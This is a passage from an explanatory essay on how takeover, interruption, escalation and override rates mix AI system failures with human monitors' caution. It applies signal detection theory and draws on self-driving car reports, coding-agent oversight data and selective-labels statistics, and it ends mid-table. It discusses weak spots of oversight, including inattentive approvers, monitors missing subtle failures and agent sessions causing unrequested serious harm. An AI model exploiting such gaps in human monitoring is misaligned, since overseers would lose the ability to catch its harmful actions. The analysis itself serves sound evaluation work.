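# Safety metrics that depend on how cautious the human monitor is

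## What takeover, escalation and override rates count

An intervention rate measures how often a person who supervises an AI system steps in to stop, correct or overrule it. Operators of self-driving cars count how often a safety driver takes the wheel, developers of coding agents count how often a programmer interrupts, and hospitals count how often doctors dismiss an automated warning. Companies, regulators and reporters use these figures as evidence that a system is safe, capable or improving. But most of the events counted are human decisions, so the rate depends both on how often the system goes wrong and on how worried the person has to be before acting.

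In a hypothetical example, two fleets of self-driving cars, A and B, run identical software on the same streets. Each fleet covers 10,000 miles with a safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel ready to take control. In each fleet, the software gets into 100 situations that look doubtful to the driver, 2 of which would end in a crash if nobody acted. Fleet A tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, so they take over 100 times, or 10 times per 1,000 miles. Fleet B tells its drivers to wait until a crash looks near. They take over 5 times, including in the 2 situations that would have ended in a crash, so the company publishes a rate of 0.5 per 1,000 miles, and by this measure its software looks twenty times better than Fleet A's.

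Some companies have given drivers the same instruction as Fleet A, though the numbers in the example are invented. *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with Automated Driving Systems (ADS)* (Khan, LeMaster and Najm, 2024) examined the reports that companies testing in California filed for 2022 and 2023. It found that in many cases drivers had taken over "out of an abundance of caution", because their instructions were to do so whenever they had doubts. *The New AV Challenge* (2018), from the American research organisation RAND, describes takeovers as an imperfect measure because drivers differ in their aversion to risk and companies instruct them differently. A longer RAND report notes that safety drivers' behaviour varies within a single company as well as between companies.

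The *monitor* is the person who watches an AI system at work and can stop, correct or overrule it. An *intervention* is any act of stopping, correcting or overruling the system. The *intervention threshold* is how dangerous or wrong a situation must look before the monitor intervenes, so a cautious monitor has a low threshold. *Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for intervention, measured in miles, hours, actions, sessions or cases, and the intervention rate is interventions divided by exposure. The *underlying failure rate* is how often the system would cause harm or error if nobody intervened. This rate is 2 per 10,000 miles for both Fleet A and Fleet B, but neither company can calculate it from its own log, because a takeover ends the situation before anyone learns how it would have turned out.

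People's thresholds for intervening differ even when their written instructions are the same. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators applied one rubric to the same 56 actions by an AI agent and marked where someone should step in. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. People also disagree about what trouble looks like. If the annotators had differed only in threshold, the 15 actions flagged by one would have included the 6 flagged by another, but those two sets had no action in common.

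Intervention rates also depend on what counts as one intervention and what the count is divided by. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) count an unbroken stretch of human control of any length as one intervention, and divide the number of interventions by all the actions the person and agent took. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), which deals with robots, includes the robot's own requests for help and defines the rate as the share of time steps during which an intervention is active, so a ten-step rescue counts ten times instead of once.

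### The metrics one by one

A **takeover** is a switch from automated to human control, called a disengagement in California's rules for test vehicles. For example, a driver may take over to steer around a parked delivery van when the car hesitates behind it. California's form listed the automated system, the test driver, a remote operator and a passenger as possible initiators, and according to Khan and colleagues human drivers began about 86% of the takeovers in 2022 and 2023. Even a takeover started by the system may reflect a lapse by the human monitor. Tesla users interviewed for *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (2023) reported that the car also ends automated driving when its steering-wheel sensor suggests that the driver is inattentive.

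With AI agents that write code or operate a browser, the usual events are the **interruption**, where a person stops the agent while it is working, and the **rejection**, where a person turns down an action or plan it has submitted for approval. For example, a programmer might interrupt an agent that is rewriting the wrong file, or reject its proposal to delete a folder. A rejection can only happen where the agent stops to ask.

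People do not always step in because the agent did poor work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, by apparent reason. In 32%, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, the user had received enough help to carry on alone.

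An **escalation** passes a case from the system, or from a first reviewer, to a person with more authority. For example, a bank's chat assistant might hand a disputed charge to a member of staff. The system usually starts the escalation, under conditions the developer sets. Claude Code's "auto mode" replaces most permission prompts with an automated check that blocks risky actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the agent goes back to asking for manual approval if it cannot make progress after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Raising those limits reduces the number of escalations even if the agent stays the same.

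An **override** is a person's reversal of the system's decision, warning or refusal. For example, a doctor might prescribe a drug despite an allergy warning, knowing that the patient has taken it safely for years. A **refusal override** lets through something the system had refused or blocked, as when auto mode stops the agent from uploading a file, the agent asks the user, and the user approves. For some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address, the automated check is designed to block the action even if the user approves it. A user who still wants the action must leave auto mode or run the command by hand, and a count of refusal overrides could easily miss that.

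A cautious monitor often takes over and rejects actions, but rarely overrides a refusal by releasing a blocked action. If a company adds takeovers and refusal overrides into one figure for "human involvement", greater caution raises one part of the total and lowers the other.

All of these metrics allow a favourable reading at both ends of the scale.

| Metric | Who triggers it | A low figure as good news | A high figure as good news |
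|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Person or system | The car copes by itself | Drivers are alert and act early |
| Interruption | Person | The agent seldom goes astray | Users are watching the work |
| Rejection | Person, once the agent asks | The agent proposes sensible steps | Users read before they approve |
| Escalation | System or first reviewer | The system settles cases alone | Hard cases reach someone qualified |
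| Override | Person | The system's decisions deserve trust | Staff use their own judgement |
| Refusal override | Person | The refusals were justified | Users quickly undo needless refusals |

Both interpretations can appear in a single report. Anthropic found that interventions per session among its own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, and took this as a sign that people needed to step in less. In the same report, it also found that new users interrupt Claude Code in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, and took the higher rate as a sign of active monitoring. Both interpretations may be right, since the findings concern different people and use different units, but someone who had only the numbers could not tell which interpretation to apply.

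Sometimes an experiment can decide the matter. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, which could mean that nearly all the proposed commands are harmless or that nobody reads them. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding study and, partway through, swapped one prompt for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, turned it down. Most prompts in daily use probably are routine, as the company itself says, but a low rejection rate plainly can coexist with very poor detection. (The testers were not working on their own projects, which may have made them careless, and Anthropic was arguing for a replacement for manual approval.)

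### Three claims that a rate may have to support

People use intervention rates to argue that something in an operation needs attention, that a system is improving, or that it is safer than a rival's. Each of these claims needs more evidence than the one before it.

If takeovers at one junction triple in a week, someone should investigate, because the cause may be a mapping error, roadworks or a nervous new driver, all of which are worth knowing about. Using the rate this way assumes only that someone logs the interventions and that monitors react to at least some of the real trouble. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, reject the takeover rate as a safety indicator but accept that many takeovers are near misses, from which engineers can find and correct flaws before an accident, and that the trend helps in planning further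 road tests. Few logged takeovers do not show that the system is safe, however, because the monitor may have stopped noticing problems.

A change in these rates shows that the system is improving only if the monitors' threshold and attentiveness, the difficulty of the work, and the rule for what counts have all stayed the same. Often at least one of these has changed. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default setting. That difference comes from changing the setting that determines when the agent pauses for permission, so it doesn't show that the model is better.

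Comparing two groups over the same period avoids much of this problem. *Wink* (2026) describes a live A/B test of a coding agent in which only some sessions had a new self-correction mechanism. Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session with the mechanism. Any general drift in their caution would have affected both groups alike. The share of the agent's tool calls that failed also dropped, from 5.29% to 5.07%, and that share does not depend on how readily engineers step in. The gain is small, but it is much better evidence of improvement than an intervention rate that falls over time.

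Even a steady fall in the takeover rate over several years has two weaknesses as evidence of safety, which Zhao and colleagues describe for self-driving cars. As the software improves, drivers are likely to trust it more and notice less, so the takeover rate can fall faster than the danger does. The newest version may also be less safe than the trend suggests, because an update can sharply raise the failure rate, and a forecast from past data will miss the change until the next failure occurs.

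An organisation can support a claim to be safer than a rival only if all of those conditions match between them, even though their staff, routes and instructions differ. Their definitions must match too, and Khan and colleagues point out that in California each company had its own definition of a reportable takeover. The comparison also assumes that fewer interventions mean less danger. In *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators must establish this link before they rank anyone, and that data suited to monitoring an operation are not automatically valid for comparing systems. They recommend starting from the claim and asking what evidence it needs, whereas evaluators usually start from whatever data exist.

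Public decisions can depend on this kind of comparison. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Conceptual Safety-Focused AV Permitting Framework* proposes five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full driverless service. An operator would advance by meeting standards on several metrics, including disengagements and collision rates. If one takeover standard applied to every operator, Fleet B could pass and Fleet A fail with the same software, and Fleet A could improve its result by telling its drivers to be less cautious.

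### Intervention rates and outcome rates

An *outcome rate*, unlike a takeover, escalation or override rate, counts harm or error that actually happened, such as crashes per million miles or the share of sessions in which an agent destroyed someone's data. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven by Waymo's self-driving cars. It counts every actual contact separately from takeovers that, according to simulation, prevented a contact.

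More human involvement does not necessarily come with better outcomes. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, even though a person has to make far more decisions with manual approval. The comparison is rough because it covers only flagged sessions and an AI model graded the harm. Differences between the people who used each mode could also explain part of the gap.

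Outcome rates are appealing but hard to use for self-driving cars because serious crashes are rare. Lin and colleagues estimate that it would take hundreds of millions of miles of driving to demonstrate a difference in severe outcomes. Takeovers are far more frequent, which is a large part of why statisticians study them.

Outcome rates also depend on the monitor. The longer RAND report observes that a safety driver reduces the risk, though imperfectly, and that this protection is lost when the driver is removed. A crash rate from supervised testing therefore describes the car and the driver together. Fleets A and B would both report zero crashes over their 10,000 miles, even though the software would have caused two crashes in each fleet without the drivers.

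## How one rate mixes the system's failures with the monitor's caution

Fleets A and B ran identical software, but real companies usually differ in both their software and their drivers' caution. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of yes-or-no decisions on uncertain evidence, shows how the two combine in a single takeover rate. Engineers developed it in the 1950s for radio receivers detecting faint signals in noise, and psychologists soon applied it to people. The classic account is David Green and John Swets's 1966 textbook. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) applied the theory to people who monitor automated factories, flight decks and power plants. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who check AI outputs for inaccuracy or unfairness.

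### From an impression of danger to a rate

Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* introduces the model with a walk on a foggy night. The walker hears what sounds like footsteps, sees a faint outline, and combines these clues into a single strength of evidence that someone is approaching. A safety driver similarly combines a cyclist's wobble, the car's speed and a late touch of the brakes into an impression of danger, which the model represents as one number, x.

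Impressions vary even among equally dangerous situations, because visibility, attention and other factors vary. In the standard model, the impression x follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. Its mean is 0 in safe situations and d′ (pronounced "d prime") in dangerous ones. The monitor intervenes whenever x is above the intervention threshold, c.

The distance d′ is the monitor's *sensitivity*, meaning how well the monitor tells dangerous situations from safe ones, whatever the threshold. If d′ is 0, the two kinds of situation look alike and the monitor can only guess when to intervene. If d′ is 3, the average dangerous situation looks worse than 99.9% of safe ones. A person's sensitivity can vary. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) points out that overseers depend on cues that are accessible, observable and timely, and that lapses in attention, motivation or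 training can stop people from noticing them. The same driver might have a high d′ for a car that drifts out of its lane and a low one for a sensor fault that has not yet affected the steering.

The *hit rate* is the share of dangerous situations in which the monitor intervenes, and the rest are *misses*. The *false-alarm rate* is the share of safe situations in which the monitor intervenes. If Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, then

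hit rate = 1 − Φ(c − d′)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c)

Lowering the threshold raises both. (Psychologists call the threshold a "criterion", and their "conservative" observer is someone who seldom reports a signal, which is the opposite of a cautious monitor. Some texts also measure c from the midpoint between the two curves, so that a threshold of 2 with a d′ of 3 appears as 0.5.)

Let p be the underlying failure rate, as a share of situations. The intervention rate R is then

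R = p(1 − Φ(c − d′)) + (1 − p)(1 − Φ(c))

The term that begins with p covers the dangerous situations the monitor caught, and the term that begins with (1 − p) covers the safe situations it interrupted needlessly. When failures are rare, even a very low false-alarm rate can produce most of the interventions, because almost all situations are safe. At p = 0.001, there are 999 safe situations for every dangerous one.

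### Two systems in the wrong order

Suppose two systems each go through 10,000 situations under equally sensitive monitors (d′ = 3). System A has the lower failure rate and the more cautious monitor.

| Per 10,000 situations | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Underlying failure rate, p | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Threshold, c | 2 | 3 |
| Dangerous situations | 10 | 20 |
| Hits | 8.4 | 10.0 |
| Misses | 1.6 | 10.0 |
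| False alarms | 227.3 | 13.5 |
| **Interventions** | **235.7** | **23.5** |

System A's monitor catches 84% of the dangerous situations and interrupts 2.3% of the safe ones, compared with half and 0.13% for System B's monitor. System B fails twice as often and its monitor misses six times as many dangerous situations, yet it has a tenth as many interventions. A regulator who ranked the two by intervention rate would pick the worse system. Nearly all of the gap in interventions comes from the thresholds. If System B's monitor also used a threshold of 2, System B would have 244 interventions, only 8 more than System A.

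The share of interventions that turned out to be necessary does not solve the problem. It is 43% for System B and under 4% for System A, which makes System B's monitor seem the better judge, even though both monitors have the same sensitivity. When danger is rare, most interventions are needless even if the monitor is good. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) describe the same problem for automatic warnings in cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that only a small proportion of alarms will correspond to a real collision, even when the detector has a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate.

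### One number and three unknowns

The formula contains three unknowns, p, d′ and c, and an intervention log supplies one number, R. Many combinations fit it. Each of these operations would log the same 23.5 interventions per 10,000 situations as System B:

| Dangerous situations | d′ | c | Hits | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 2.87 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 3 | 3.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 20 | 2 | 2.88 | 3.8 | 16.2 |
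| 100 | 3 | 3.75 | 22.6 | 77.4 |

The failure rate differs by a factor of 20 across these operations, and the number of misses by a factor of about 35. Collecting more data would not separate them, because driving a hundred times as far would only give a company a more precise value for the same single number, R.

Laboratory researchers avoid this problem by deciding which trials contain a signal. In a worked example, Landy takes 60 trials with a signal and 60 without. The observer says "yes" on 47 of the trials with a signal and 21 of the others, which gives a hit rate of 78% and a false-alarm rate of 35%. From those two rates, Landy can calculate the observer's sensitivity (d′ = 1.17) and criterion (c = 0.39). Someone who knew only that the observer said "yes" 68 times in 120 trials could not work out either value. An operator with an intervention log has only a similar total and doesn't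 know how many of the situations were dangerous. Planting test cases whose danger is known in advance would supply the missing rates.

### The threshold that costs least

Monitors have reasons for their thresholds. Let m be the cost of a miss and f the cost of a false alarm. The expected cost per situation is

p · m · Φ(c − d′) + (1 − p) · f · (1 − Φ(c))

Raising c slightly adds some misses and removes some false alarms. At the cheapest threshold these two changes cancel out. If φ is the height of the bell curve, that happens where

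p · m · φ(c − d′) = (1 − p) · f · φ(c)

Dividing gives φ(c − d′)/φ(c) = β, with

β = ((1 − p)/p) × (f/m)

The ratio φ(c − d′)/φ(c) is how many times likelier an impression of strength c is in a dangerous situation than in a safe one. For two bell curves with standard deviation 1, it equals exp(cd′ − d′²/2). Taking logarithms and solving for c gives

c = d′/2 + ln(β)/d′

Landy reaches the same formula by comparing the expected values of answering "yes" and "no". *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) uses the same β for people who check AI-assisted work for unsupported statements. Both also count the benefits of correct decisions, which m and f can include.

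The monitor should intervene as soon as the odds of danger, given everything the monitor knows and sees, exceed f/m. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should step in once the odds reach 1 to 1,000. How often danger occurs and how much harm it does often favour different thresholds. In Landy's example of airport baggage screening, bombs are extremely rare, which favours a high threshold, but missing one is a disaster, which favours a low one.

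The formula also gives how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for a given threshold to be optimal. System A's threshold of 2 is optimal if a miss is about 220 times as bad as a false alarm, and System B's threshold of 3 is optimal if a miss is only 5.5 times as bad. A ratio of 5.5 might be reasonable for an agent that sorts emails, but it is hard to defend for a car. No single threshold is correct, because a threshold can only be optimal for some stated goal, as Maniscalco, Charles and Peters (2024) stress in *Optimal metacognitive decision strategies in signal detection theory*. A company that pays for every delay and a pedestrian in front of the car would assign different values to m and f.

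### What happens when the system improves

Because β contains p, the optimal threshold depends on how often the system fails. As the system improves and failures become rarer, β and c both rise, so a rational monitor becomes less cautious.

Suppose again that d′ = 3, and that a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. At p = 0.001, β is almost exactly 1, the best threshold is 1.50, and the monitor intervenes 677 times per 10,000 situations. If an update halves p to 0.0005, the odds of danger that the monitor should assign before looking at a situation fall from 1:999 to 1:1,999, so it needs evidence twice as strong to justify intervening. The best threshold rises to 1.73 and interventions fall to 422, a drop of 38%. If the monitor had kept the old threshold, interventions would have fallen only to 673, a drop of 0.6%.

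| What changes | c | Interventions per 10,000 | Misses per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.50 | 677 | 0.67 |
| Failures halve, threshold stays | 1.50 | 673 | 0.33 |
| Failures halve, monitor adjusts | 1.73 | 422 | 0.51 |
| Monitor wrongly believes that failures have halved | 1.73 | 426 | 1.02 |
| Same system, better display (d′ = 4) | 2.00 | 237 | 0.23 |

The 38% drop in interventions mostly reflects a less cautious monitor, since 251 of the 256 interventions that disappear are false alarms. It is only by coincidence fairly close to the true 50% drop in failures. If the company had announced an improvement without making one, interventions would still have fallen by 37%, while misses would have risen by half, and the log would look practically the same as after a real improvement. These figures illustrate the worry of Zhao and colleagues that drivers' growing trust can make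 takeovers fall faster than the danger does.

Adjusting the threshold after a real improvement is still the best policy overall, but it reduces the safety gain. Misses fall by about a quarter, whereas they would have fallen by half with the old threshold. The intervention rate can also fall because the monitor has become better at detecting danger. A display that raises d′ from 3 to 4 cuts both interventions and missed dangerous situations to about a third, even though the system fails exactly as often as before.

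### Whether people adjust as the model predicts

Experiments on visual search give good evidence that people raise their thresholds when targets become rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, in which people looked for things such as weapons in luggage or signs of disease in medical images. When targets went from appearing in about half of the trials to being uncommon, the threshold rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, a very large effect. Sensitivity did not change reliably. The true effect may be somewhat smaller, since the larger and more precise studies found smaller shifts. Most of the "rare" conditions had targets in 2 to 5% of trials, so there is little evidence for failure rates as low as System A's 0.1%.

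Road scenes produce the same pattern. Song and Wolfe (2024), in *Highly dangerous road hazards are not immune from the low prevalence effect*, reanalysed experiments in which drivers watched clips lasting a third of a second and said whether each showed a hazard that required an immediate response. Hazards appeared in half of the clips in one session and 4% in another. A separate group of 48 drivers rated each clip's danger from 0 to 1. When participants learned after every clip whether they had been right, the level of danger at which they said "hazard" half the time was 0.30 higher in the 4% session. Without feedback, it was 0.13 higher. In the feedback experiment, participants missed even the most dangerous quarter of the hazards at least twice as often when hazards were rare.

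Feedback matters for monitors because they get so little of it. A safety driver finds out about a miss when the car hits something, but usually never learns whether a takeover was necessary. Song and Wolfe's closest equivalent is an experiment that gave feedback only after a missed hazard, and there the shift was 0.23. So one might expect a monitor's threshold to rise as failures become rarer, though by less than in experiments with full feedback. (Pressing a key after a video clip is of course a long way from driving.)

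Two other findings count against using the 38% as a forecast. Landy reports that people typically move their threshold in the right direction, but not as far as they should according to the formula. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people who sorted items into categories without feedback did the opposite. As examples of a category became rare, they widened their idea of what belonged to it. A monitor who reacted like that would intervene over smaller and smaller flaws as the system improved, so the rate would fall too little or even rise.

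The software a monitor uses can also shift their threshold. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compares AI tools that recommend an answer with tools that help people weigh a hypothesis, and finds that people can perform equally well with both while using different thresholds. A company that redesigned the interface its monitors use could therefore change its intervention rate without changing the system or the quality of the monitors' decisions.

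### Where the model is too simple

The formula treats every situation as either safe or dangerous. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000), in *Fuzzy Signal Detection Theory*, argue that most real signals come in degrees and depend on context. In their main example, air traffic control, two aircraft in low-altitude cruise are officially in conflict when they come within 5 nautical miles horizontally and 1,000 feet vertically of each other. In airspace full of climbing and descending planes, a controller may act when two aircraft are still 8 miles apart, because they could close in while the controller is busy elsewhere. If both planes are in level flight, a separation of 6 miles may cause little concern. Parasuraman and colleagues propose giving each event a degree of danger between 0 and 1 and computing hits and false alarms from those degrees. This keeps more of the information, but someone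 still has to choose the function that converts miles into degrees of danger. Intervention rates depend on more than the monitor's behaviour, because p itself depends on where an evaluator draws the line between a failure and an untidy success.

Situations are also not independent of one another. A hundred doubtful moments on one foggy morning share the same fog, stretch of road and tired driver. The average rate is still R, but a measurement of it is much less certain than it would be if the situations were independent. Chance alone would usually move System A's total of 236 interventions by up to about 30 in either direction if they were independent, and by up to about 95 if they came in bursts of ten. An intervention also changes which situations come next. If a programmer stops an agent at its fifth step, the agent never reaches the doubtful sixth, so a cautious monitor and a relaxed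 one see different sets of situations.

The bell curves are also an assumption, and the results depend heavily on their tails. System B's monitor makes 13.5 false alarms per 10,000 situations because so little of a normal curve lies more than 3 standard deviations above its mean. If impressions of safe situations were 20% more spread out, the same threshold would produce 62 false alarms, and System B's interventions would triple. Landy shows how to extend the theory to curves of unequal width and to other shapes. The rule of comparing the two likelihoods still applies in those cases, although the simple formula for c no longer holds.

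A more worrying departure is a failure that gives no impression of danger, such as a wrong figure in a well-written summary. Suppose a fifth of System A's failures look exactly like safe situations. The monitor then misses 3.2 dangerous situations per 10,000, twice as many as before, but the number of interventions only falls from 236 to 234, a change no one would notice in a log.

The threshold is also unlikely to stay at one value. Landy cites experiments in which it shifted within a single block of trials, and a company's total combines data from many people. Suppose every driver in a fleet had a d′ of 3, but half used a threshold of 2 and half used a threshold of 3. An analyst who pooled their hits and false alarms would estimate a d′ of about 2.7 and wrongly conclude that the drivers were less perceptive than they are.

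### When the rate does follow the failure rate

None of these complications makes R more informative about p, but there are conditions under which it becomes a useful guide. Write H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate. The formula then becomes

R = F + p(H − F)

If the threshold and sensitivity stay fixed, so do H and F, and R rises and falls with p, but the change in R may be small. With System A's monitor, doubling the failure rate adds only 8 interventions to 236, which is well within chance variation. R is roughly proportional to p only if false alarms are also few compared with hits, meaning F is much smaller than p × H.

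This condition is hard to meet when failures are rare. With p = 0.001 and d′ = 3, the threshold has to rise to about 3.4 before even half of the interventions are necessary, and there the monitor misses two thirds of the dangerous situations. A company could raise the threshold so that its statistic counts fewer unnecessary interventions, but this would let more harm through.

The condition is much easier to meet when failures are obvious. If d′ is 6 and the threshold is 4, the monitor intervenes 10.1 times per 10,000 situations, and 9.8 of those interventions are necessary. Halving the failure rate then cuts interventions by 48%, to 5.2, so the intervention rate is a good guide to the trend in failures. A car stopping dead in a junction or a coding agent repeating the same failing command might be nearly this obvious, but a subtle misjudgement of another driver's intentions would not be.

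Even in the favourable case, R estimates p × H rather than p, so two companies can compare their rates only if their monitors catch the same share of dangerous situations. Each company would also have to show that few of its interventions were false alarms, which requires judging what the system would have done if the monitor had not stepped in.

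## What would have happened without the intervention

When a safety driver takes over, nobody learns what the car would have done by itself. If the driver does nothing, the next few seconds usually show whether that was the right decision. The company therefore sees how the car handles situations only when its monitors judge them safe.

### Missing outcomes in courts and clinics

Courts have the same gap in their records. A judge who decides on bail has to predict whether the defendant would come back for trial, but the court finds out only if the judge releases the defendant. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem, using "labels" to mean the known outcomes from which a machine-learning model learns. Since judges choose whom to release, the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample, and the rate at which they miss trial may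 not hold for the defendants who stayed in jail.

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, studied 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear in court. Released defendants can be a poor guide to how jailed defendants with similar records would have behaved, because judges also see things that no database contains. Suppose that judges never release young defendants with gang tattoos, and that these tattoos predict crime. Estimates based on the released young defendants would then make the jailed ones look safer than they are. Similarly, a safety driver may notice that a pedestrian is looking at a phone, but the log records only "takeover". *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of answers when the decision-maker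 has such unrecorded information. It gives a single figure only by assuming that recorded information accounts for which outcomes are missing.

Comparing judges helps to estimate what jailed defendants would have done if released. Cases in New York are assigned to judges roughly at random, and the most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants, about 22 percentage points more than the strictest fifth. The lenient judges' cases therefore show the behavior of many defendants whom a strict judge would have jailed. Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could cut failures to appear by 24.7% without jailing more people. Even on the extreme assumption that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have failed to appear, 58% of that gain remained. Safety drivers who intervene less often would similarly show what happens without an intervention, but they would also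 let some crashes happen.

It is easier to compare two supervised operations than to find out how a system would do alone. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, uses loans to explain a result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. Suppose a lender randomly assigns applicants to loan officers who have AI advice or to officers who don't. Nobody knows how many of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. But the total number of would-be defaulters should be about the same in both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison, and the lender can measure which officers decide better. The trial can give only a range for how the AI would do by itself, because the unknown outcomes of applicants whom the AI would accept but the officers rejected don't cancel out.

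Medical researchers call a closely related problem *verification bias*. It arises when doctors give the definitive test mainly to patients whose first test looked abnormal. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among the patients with biopsies, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a hit rate of 91%. But if 5 in 40 normal scans hide a cancer, there should be about 50 cancers among all 400, and about 67 among the 100 abnormal scans. The scan's real hit rate is then 67 out of 117, or 57%. (Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity".)

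When the correction depends on a few cases, a single case can change it substantially. The corrected hit rate would be 77% if the 40 biopsies had found two cancers and 87% if they had found one. The correction also assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy.

Doctors follow up on alarms and know little about the other patients. A company with human monitors has the opposite problem, because it sees what happens when they stay passive but knows little about what would have happened if they had not intervened. To apply the medical correction, it would have to let a random sample of alarming situations continue without intervention. No one could do that with a cyclist in front of a car, but the developer of a coding agent could run a rejected command in a disposable copy of the project.

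A company might instead train a model on the outcomes it has and use it to predict the rest, but those predictions can be badly wrong. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) trained three models to predict from a heart tracing whether a patient would need a blocked artery treated, using only patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive test. Among tested patients, the models ranked a patient who needed treatment above one who didn't 74 to 77% of the time. Nobody knew which untested patients had blocked arteries, so the check on that group used major cardiac events instead. The models ranked untested patients who went on to have such an event above those who didn't only 38 to 48% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The researchers' explanation is that doctors tested patients with normal-looking tracings only if something else, such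 as symptoms, was worrying, so among tested patients a normal tracing could go with disease. A takeover in a scene that appears calm in the car's sensor data may be a similar case, because the driver probably had a reason that the sensors missed.

### Worst-case bounds

Without any assumptions about the missing outcomes, a company can still work out a range for the underlying failure rate. Let M be misses per situation, R the intervention rate, and q the share of interventions that were necessary. The underlying failure rate is then

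p = M + R × q

The company can count M and R, but q could be anything from 0 to 1, so p could be anywhere from M, if every intervention was needless, to M + R, if every one was necessary. These limits are *worst-case bounds*, which the economist Charles Manski introduced for missing data in 1989. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) describes them as the widest range of values consistent with the observed data. They can be useful even when they are wide. In the New York data, 11.3% of all defendants were released and failed to appear, and judges jailed another 26.4%. If judges had released everyone, between 11.3% and 37.7% would have failed to appear.

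For systems A and B from the previous section, the bounds are as follows.

| Per 10,000 situations | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Interventions | 235.7 | 23.5 |
| Lowest possible failure rate | 1.6 | 10.0 |
| Highest possible failure rate | 237.3 | 33.5 |
| True failure rate | 10 | 20 |

System A is twice as safe as System B, but its range contains all of System B's, so the data cannot show which is safer. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that the width of such bounds equals the share of missing outcomes. In a supervised system, that share is the intervention rate, so a more cautious monitor leaves more uncertainty about the system. System B's range is narrow largely because its monitor let ten dangerous situations end in harm.

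Assumptions can narrow the range, but they make the estimate less credible. The usual assumption is that outcomes are *missing at random*, which here would mean that situations with an intervention were no more dangerous than the others. For System A, this gives a failure rate of about 1.6 per 10,000, less than a sixth of the true rate. The assumption is plainly wrong for a monitor who intervenes when things look dangerous. Evidence about individual interventions is more useful. If reviewers could establish that 200 of System A's 236 interventions were unnecessary, the upper bound would fall from 237 to 37.

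Even the lower bound requires the company to notice when a monitor should have intervened but didn't. A crash is hard to overlook, but if a coding agent introduces a subtle error and the user approves it, the error may surface months later or never.

### Replaying a takeover in software

Self-driving car companies estimate q by *re-simulation*, which replays a takeover in software as if the driver had not acted. Google used it for its first takeover report to California, which covered 2014 to 2015. Robohub's *Google’s detailed intervention rates reveal the real unsolved problem of robocars* (2016) reports that Google found 13 "simulated contacts", takeovers without which the car would have hit something. Two involved traffic cones, and reckless driving by others caused three. Fortune (2016) reports that Google had driven 424,331 miles on public roads since September 2014, or about 33,000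 miles per simulated contact. Fortune also mentions 17 actual accidents, none Google's fault, but is vague about the period, so the two counts may not cover the same miles.

Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, described its method in more detail in 2020. Engineers give the driving software the recorded sensor data and the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover, and simulate what the car would have done over the next few seconds. They use the software version that was running at the time, because later versions have learned from these same takeovers. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with the recorded position of another road user.

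An overlap in the replay doesn't always mean there would have been a crash. In Waymo's example, the car slows for a pedestrian near a crosswalk. The safety driver sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and keeps up the speed, so the vehicle behind has no reason to brake. In the replay, the Waymo car slows down and the recorded vehicle behind drives into it, although a real driver would probably have braked. So when there is an overlap, Waymo replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision.

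*Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* reports 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Two of the 29 were real collisions that followed a takeover. According to the replay, they would have been worse without the takeover.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
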